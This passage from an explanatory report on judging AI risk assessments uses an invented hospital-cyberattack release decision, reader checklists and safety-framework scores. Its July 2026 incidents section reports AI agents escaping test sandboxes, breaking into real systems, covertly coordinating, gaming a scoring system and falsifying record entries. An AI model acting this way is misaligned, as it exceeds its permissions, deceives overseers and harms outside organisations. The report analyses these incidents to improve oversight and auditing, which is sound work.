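OpenAI has since given people more ways to use the technology. On 22 September it added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High, and a week later it added always-on agents that run on Astra. On 5 November it launched a model for security researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits these researchers set, and Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, calls it an Astra model. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported Astra's success on the Zero Energy range. This result supports the Critical rating, but it doesn't show whether the restrictions have prevented attacks, because nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

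### The invented developer decides

The invented developer has now finished its own assessment. In its tests, the unrestricted model took over the simulated hospital network in 14 of 20 runs, far above the capability threshold of 10 per cent. An outside team then got round Option C's restrictions in nine days. The results for the three options are:

| Method | A: vetted users only | B: full public release | C: restricted release with triggers |
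|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario planning (largest regret) | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Capability analysis | Few attackers get the model | Attackers get everything the tests found | Restrictions failed after nine days |
| Quantitative modelling (savings minus added losses per year) | 10 − 4 = +$6 million | 30 − 46.2 = −$16.2 million | 28 − 18.6 = +$9.4 million |
| Ethical evaluation | Protects only 4.5 per cent of small hospitals | Small hospitals bear a risk they never accepted | Acceptable if small hospitals get a real benefit |

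Option B is the easiest to reject. It exceeds the $25 million risk threshold, and it has the lowest expected loss in the scenario table only if the slow-progress future is more than 80 per cent likely.

The results for A and C conflict. Scenario planning and the risk model both favour C, but both assume that its restrictions work, and the outside team showed that they don't. If the restrictions fail permanently, C becomes equivalent to B and its largest regret rises from 1 to 7. A gives attackers the least help, but ethical evaluation counts against it because A leaves out most of the small hospitals.

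Adding up the scores from each method would let C's good score in the scenarios offset its failed restrictions, even though that score depends on the restrictions working. It is better to work out how long the restrictions can fail before C becomes worse than A. While they hold, C is worth $3.4 million a year more than A. Without them, attacks cost another $27.6 million a year. C is therefore the better option only if the restrictions are out of action for less than about 12 per cent of the year (3.4 / 27.6), or 45 days.

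The restrictions don't have to be perfect, as long as the developer notices failures and fixes them quickly. Getting reports of attacks from hospitals is therefore more urgent than adding another layer of filters. The 45 days are also optimistic, because criminals still know about any flaws they found before they lost access.

A would also come out ahead of C, even if the restrictions worked, if added losses under both options were about 23 per cent higher than estimated. Waiting three months under A would cost comparatively little, about $0.85 million if C is better.

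The developer decides to start with Option A and move to Option C after three months if it meets four conditions:

- **Restrictions:** a new outside team spends 30 days trying to get round them, and the developer detects and closes every successful route within two weeks.
- **Reporting:** hospitals, insurers and police agree to pass on evidence from attacks, and a drill shows that a report leads to narrower access within two weeks.
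- **Small hospitals:** from the first day of Option A, the developer's staff scan these hospitals' software free of charge, and the developer pays for urgent repairs.
- **Attackers:** evidence from police and security companies doesn't put the baseline number of criminal groups above 120.

The third condition addresses the ethical objection to A without giving more people access to the model. It also gives small hospitals a specific benefit before C exposes them to more risk. If the scans miss many of these hospitals, the ethical objection applies again, and the developer should delay C even if the other conditions are met.

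One of the developer's reviewers still objects that free repairs don't amount to consent, and that patients may be harmed at a hospital whose software the scan can't read. The developer records her objection and agrees to check again after six months how many such hospitals there are.

Once Option C begins, the developer will return to Option A if failures of the restrictions add up to 30 days in any year, which leaves a margin below the 45 days. It will also return to Option A after any serious incident that fits none of its pathways, and stay there until it understands what it missed. It will repeat its tests before every upgrade.

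If a rival released an equally capable, unrestricted model, the developer would reconsider Option B, because Option C's restrictions would then protect hospitals much less. It would estimate the losses again with the rival's model in the baseline, and choose B only if the extra savings for defenders exceeded the extra losses and small hospitals still received enough help to make the risk acceptable.

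## Judging whether an assessment is any good

Most people who rely on a risk assessment had no part in writing it. In our invented case, suppose the developer sends its assessment of Option C to an association of small hospitals. The association can't rerun the tests or question the experts, but it can learn a lot from the document by making six checks. Their order matters because a precise loss estimate is no use if it answers the wrong question.

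### Six checks for a reader

The association should first check whether the assessment identifies the decision it is meant to inform. A weak assessment opens with a sentence such as "This report reviews the safety of our model" and names no options, so no result could count against the developer's plans. A better one states who is deciding, which version of the model the decision covers, what the alternatives are and which results would have led to a different choice.

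The next thing to check is the list of pathways to harm. A good list shows who does what to whom in each pathway, and which pathways the developer set aside and why. Weak lists have only headings such as "cyber misuse" and "loss of control", perhaps with "not applicable" beside some of them. A quick check is whether the list includes a pathway with no malicious user and one that begins before release.

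The third check is whether the tests could have shown danger. A report that the model did not complete the attack is weak evidence if the developer leaves out the number of runs, the computing budget and whether the safeguards were off. The association should ask how often a dangerous model would have failed the same test. If the developer can't answer, the model's failure is little evidence that it is safe.

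The fourth thing to check is whether the assessment states its assumptions and gives ranges. A single figure based on unlisted "conservative assumptions" is a warning sign. In the invented case, the developer could truthfully report that Option C adds $18.6 million a year in losses, but this would mislead every reader who didn't know that the figure assumes the restrictions hold.

Readers should be especially careful when an assessment assumes that a safeguard is running everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. The company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. An estimate of how well the filters work would not have applied to those chats.

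The fifth check is who reviewed the work. A claim that external experts reviewed the assessment is weak without their names, the material they saw, the questions they could ask and what they disagreed with.

Finally, the association should find out what would make the assessment out of date. "We will update this document as appropriate" commits the developer to nothing. A useful document has a date, a list of events that would invalidate it, such as a model upgrade or a serious incident, and an explanation of what happens after such an event. If the old assessment stays in force until staff finish a new one, the developer faces no consequence for delaying.

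A regular schedule helps but isn't enough. Anthropic publishes its risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 14 August edition covers the period up to 15 July. Eight days after that cutoff, Anthropic began a review that uncovered break-ins by its own models.

### Scores for developers' safety frameworks

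SaferAI has applied a much longer list of checks to safety frameworks, the policies developers publish to explain how they will identify, assess and reduce severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies that had published a framework after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four areas that count equally. On each criterion, a framework scores from 0 per cent, if it doesn't mention the subject, to 100 per cent. A phrase such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise.

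| Area | Median score | Highest score | Score from combining the best provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** | **54%** |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8 per cent. The last column shows what a hypothetical company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. It would score three times the median, so much of the shortfall isn't due to a lack of known methods. Risk analysis has the lowest score in that column, which fits with how immature its methods are.

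The companies scored low on risk modelling, which here means working out how a hazard could lead to harm. Meta scored 41 per cent because it describes concrete threat scenarios and commits to mapping their causes. xAI scored 31 per cent, and the other ten scored between 4 and 29 per cent. No company published a probability or severity for its pathways to harm. None scored above 10 per cent for seeking kinds of risk not already on its list, and all scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept.

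These scores depend on demanding criteria, which Stelling and colleagues adapted from industries with decades of practice. The criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. SaferAI develops risk-modelling methods and, as the study discloses, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent. Another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent, the same as SaferAI did, but gave Meta 5 per cent compared with SaferAI's 21. Much of that difference arises because AI Lab Watch counts a company's wider safety work, while SaferAI counts only the framework.

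Companies can also break the commitments in their frameworks. xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. Conversely, a company with careful staff but a short policy would score badly. Even a full description earns marks only for being included, so a company could score well with a threshold that is far too high.

The scores are also becoming outdated, because Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The list of missing parts is therefore more useful than the ranking. Events in 2026 made one of those parts, the search for unfamiliar risks, look especially important.

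### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face. No human told them to do this, and they were trying to pass their tests.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular.

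Both companies had assessed what their models could do in an attack and had safeguards against criminals who might use them. OpenAI had also tested the barrier around its test environment. But a misuse assessment starts by describing the people who might misuse a system, and no such people were involved here, so a reviewer who followed only that procedure would have missed this pathway.

Testing itself created risk because both companies had switched off safeguards to measure their models' full ability. OpenAI also hadn't extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. A claim in either company's assessment that "all tests took place in a secure, isolated environment" would have looked reassuring but been wrong.

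OpenAI's assessors had also considered agents only one at a time. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Testing a single agent would not have shown what the agents could do together.

The test material also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A routine check for broken questions would have been a safety measure as well as a way to make the score more accurate.

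People had chances to interrupt the pathway. An internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI's technical report shows that agents were in contact again the next day. An assessment would have missed this weakness if it covered only the barrier, and not who could stop a test and on what evidence.

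OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after it knew what the agents had done. A fairer test would use incidents that the people who built the monitors had never seen.

Anthropic's case shows how easily rare behaviour escapes notice. If a reviewer had picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been:

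1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4 per cent

A letter from the office of US Representative Casar points out that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed either.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches their developers' intentions. This had some basis, since the models had false information about where they were. One continued after recognising that its target was real, one reached the correct conclusion but then reasoned its way to the wrong one, and the newest stopped. But correcting the set-up doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate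 test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of these models, Mythos 5, internet access and it took unauthorised actions. In a later assessment, Anthropic was more critical of itself, writing that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

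The invented developer should add the risks of its own testing to its assessment. It ran an unrestricted model against a copy of a hospital network, and a mistake in the set-up could have connected that model to a real hospital. The association should ask what the model could have reached, who was watching the runs and whether that person could stop them without asking a manager.

### What an outside reviewer can add

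Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to examine the Hugging Face attack. They spoke with nine of the company's researchers and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI and METR reached somewhat different views of the agents' motives. OpenAI emphasised attempts to look up solutions, though it also described agents trying to satisfy the scoring system. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop an agent that is trying to deceive the marker. METR also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records. The cases it found were small experiments, but they give reviewers reason to check where a record comes from before relying on it.

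The outsiders also improved the evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, which gave them a better idea of how typical the behaviour was.

Yet the review covered only part of what a regulator would want to know. OpenAI set the dates it covered, which left out the earlier events in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover whether the safeguards were effective or whether the planned repairs would be adequate. METR's report is therefore strong evidence about how the agents behaved, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI's new controls do or don't work.

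The amount of data created another weakness, because the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Using a different company's model might have reduced the risk of being misled, although that model could also have made errors.

### Access, confidentiality and payment

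The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI it got records and interviews, but it couldn't run the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had cut off access to that model after the incident, which was sensible for security but prevented outsiders from reproducing its behaviour.

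More access usually comes with more confidentiality. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. METR stated at the top that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it noted otherwise. Such a statement is valuable because readers can't otherwise tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing fact.

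An auditor paid by the company it assesses may be biased by the hope of being hired again. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. It also acknowledged that its judgement during drafting and editing was affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness makes them easier to trust. Still, an auditor that depends on a company's goodwill for access isn't fully independent, even if it charges nothing. One solution would be for all developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to choose the auditor.

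Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for long periods, could notice problems that a visitor would arrive too late to see. One at OpenAI might have questioned the decision on 27 June not to stop the evaluation. But after a year in the same office as a team, they may adopt its assumptions. They therefore need the right to report concerns outside the company, and readers should check whether the contract grants it.

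Illinois will require audits from 2028, so a developer won't be able to avoid one by not inviting an auditor. But an audit's value also depends on what it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not apply to the research model that did most of the work in the breach, because OpenAI never released it. An audit limited to products on sale would also miss unreleased models.

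### Testing estimates against later events

An outside reviewer can judge whether an estimate was reasonable, but only events can show whether it was right. To make that possible, the developer has to write down a probability, a date and a precise description of the event before it happens. Forecasters often mark the result with the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose the invented developer had put a 5 per cent chance on an outside team getting round its restrictions within 30 days. The team did it in nine days, so the score is (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90. One bad score could be bad luck, but if the developer made 40 forecasts at 5 per cent and 15 of the events happened, luck would not be a believable explanation.

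Few estimates of AI risk have been tested this way, partly because many contain no number. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. The change is informative, but no later event could show which rating was correct.

Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score even when they are given as numbers. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent. A year without a catastrophe is 1.1 times as likely if the first expert is right as if the second is (0.99/0.90). It would take about 24 such years for the evidence to favour the first expert by ten to one, and by then the systems they assessed would no longer be in use.

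Frequent harms provide data sooner, but the data may not show whether an assessment was right. The developer's risk model implies about 16 successful attacks on hospitals a year without the release and 29 under Option C. If the attacks are independent, a year with 22 attacks is about equally likely under either figure. A warning can also look like a false alarm if hospitals act on it and prevent the attacks.

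Incomplete records also make forecasts hard to score. In June 2026, anyone scoring a forecast of AI break-ins would have missed those by Anthropic's models, because nobody had found them yet. A public incident monitor now lists them in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but the summary is AI-generated. Anyone scoring forecasts with such a database should check the original reports and allow time for late discoveries. Forecasters also have to agree on what counts. For example, it may be unclear whether "loss of control" includes a model that attacked a real company because it believed it was in a simulation.

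The developer can avoid some of these problems by predicting the steps of a pathway instead of the final disaster. Before launching Option C, it could publish predictions of how likely outsiders are to get round its restrictions in each of the next twelve months, how long it will take to notice, and what share of attacked hospitals will send a report. Within a year the association would have dozens of results to compare with the predictions. Accurate predictions of these steps wouldn't prove that the estimate of the final harm was right, but repeated errors would be a strong reason to distrust it. The association should ask for the developer's previous forecasts, including the ones that were wrong, before it relies on the next set.
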